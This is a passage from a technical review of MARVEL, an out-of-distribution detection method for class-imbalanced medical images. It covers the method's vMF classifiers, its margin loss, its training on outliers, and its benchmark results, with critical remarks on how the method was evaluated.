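The CIFAR datasets have the same number of images in every class, but medical data often contain a few common diseases and many rare ones. A rare class has few training images, so a detector can easily mistake new examples of it for OOD inputs. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) addresses this by changing the classifier, adding margins for rare classes and training on outliers.

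The classifier models each class with a vMF distribution that has its own concentration $\kappa_c$. If $X_c$ is a random embedding from class $c$, its logit for an embedding $\mathbf{z}$ is

$$\ell_c(\mathbf{z}) = \log\frac{Z_d(\kappa_c)}{Z_d(\|\kappa_c\boldsymbol\mu_c+\mathbf{z}\|)} = \log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\mathbf{z}^\top X_c)\big].$$

Anudeep and Sundaresan derive the first form of the logit from the vMF distribution's normalising factor. The second form shows that the logit equals ProCo's class score at a temperature of 1. For very large concentrations, the logit becomes the cosine to the prototype. At lower concentrations, a tight class gets a higher score than a looser one near its prototype but a lower score farther away, as in SIREN.

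MARVEL trains three of these classifiers on the same features. If $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\neq y}\exp\big(\ell_c-\ell_y+b\log\tfrac{\pi_c}{\pi_y}\big)\Big), \qquad b = 0,\ 1\text{ or }2.$$

With $b = 0$, the classifier does not adjust for class size. For an image from a class 50 times rarer than another, $b = 1$ adds a margin of $\log 50 = 3.9$, and $b = 2$ adds 7.8. The network must give the rare class a much higher logit to reach the same loss. The logits in the formula lie between −1 and 1, so the network could not fully meet these margins unless the implementation also scales the logits.

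The outliers are everyday photographs from ImageNet-100. Three classifiers treat them as an extra class, and a fourth only separates ID images from outliers. The detector averages the outlier probabilities from all four, so it does not measure a distance.

Anudeep and Sundaresan tested MARVEL on images of retinas (RFMiD), skin lesions (ISIC2019) and colon tissue (NCTCRC), with 50 times as many training images in the largest class as in the smallest. They used five kinds of OOD input: withheld disease or tissue classes, corrupted ID images, two sets of medical images from other sources, and everyday photographs. The corrupted images would not count as OOD in most image studies, since their classes appear in the training data. The table compares MARVEL's FPR95 with the lowest value among five earlier methods.

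| ID data | All five kinds, MARVEL | All five kinds, best other | Withheld classes, MARVEL | Withheld classes, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFMiD | 21.11% | 29.56% | 91.15% | 91.15% |
| ISIC2019 | 32.85% | 45.34% | 94.68% | 94.83% |
| NCTCRC | 36.49% | 52.05% | 83.93% | 91.24% |

MARVEL has the best averages by a clear margin, though the 36.9-point improvement in the abstract for NCTCRC is over a weaker method. It also classified ID images more accurately than the other methods on all three datasets. But it accepted most images from withheld classes, and on the skin data it did no better than random guessing. A doctor would probably care most about withheld classes, since everyday photographs rarely end up in a medical system.

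Much of the gain comes from training on outliers. Removing the separate outlier classifier lowered AUROC by 9 to 11 points on the three datasets. Replacing a simpler vMF classifier with the new one raised AUROC by 8.4 points on RFMiD and 4.3 on ISIC2019, but by only 0.2 on NCTCRC.

Distance scores did poorly on MARVEL's features. On RFMiD, FPR95 was 85.11% with KNN and 81.30% with the Mahalanobis score, compared with 21.47% with the classifier probabilities. Anudeep and Sundaresan did not test CIDER or PALM on these datasets, so their results don't show how well prototype losses and distance scores handle rare classes. A KNN score seems likely to have trouble with them, because a rare class may have fewer than $k$ training images.
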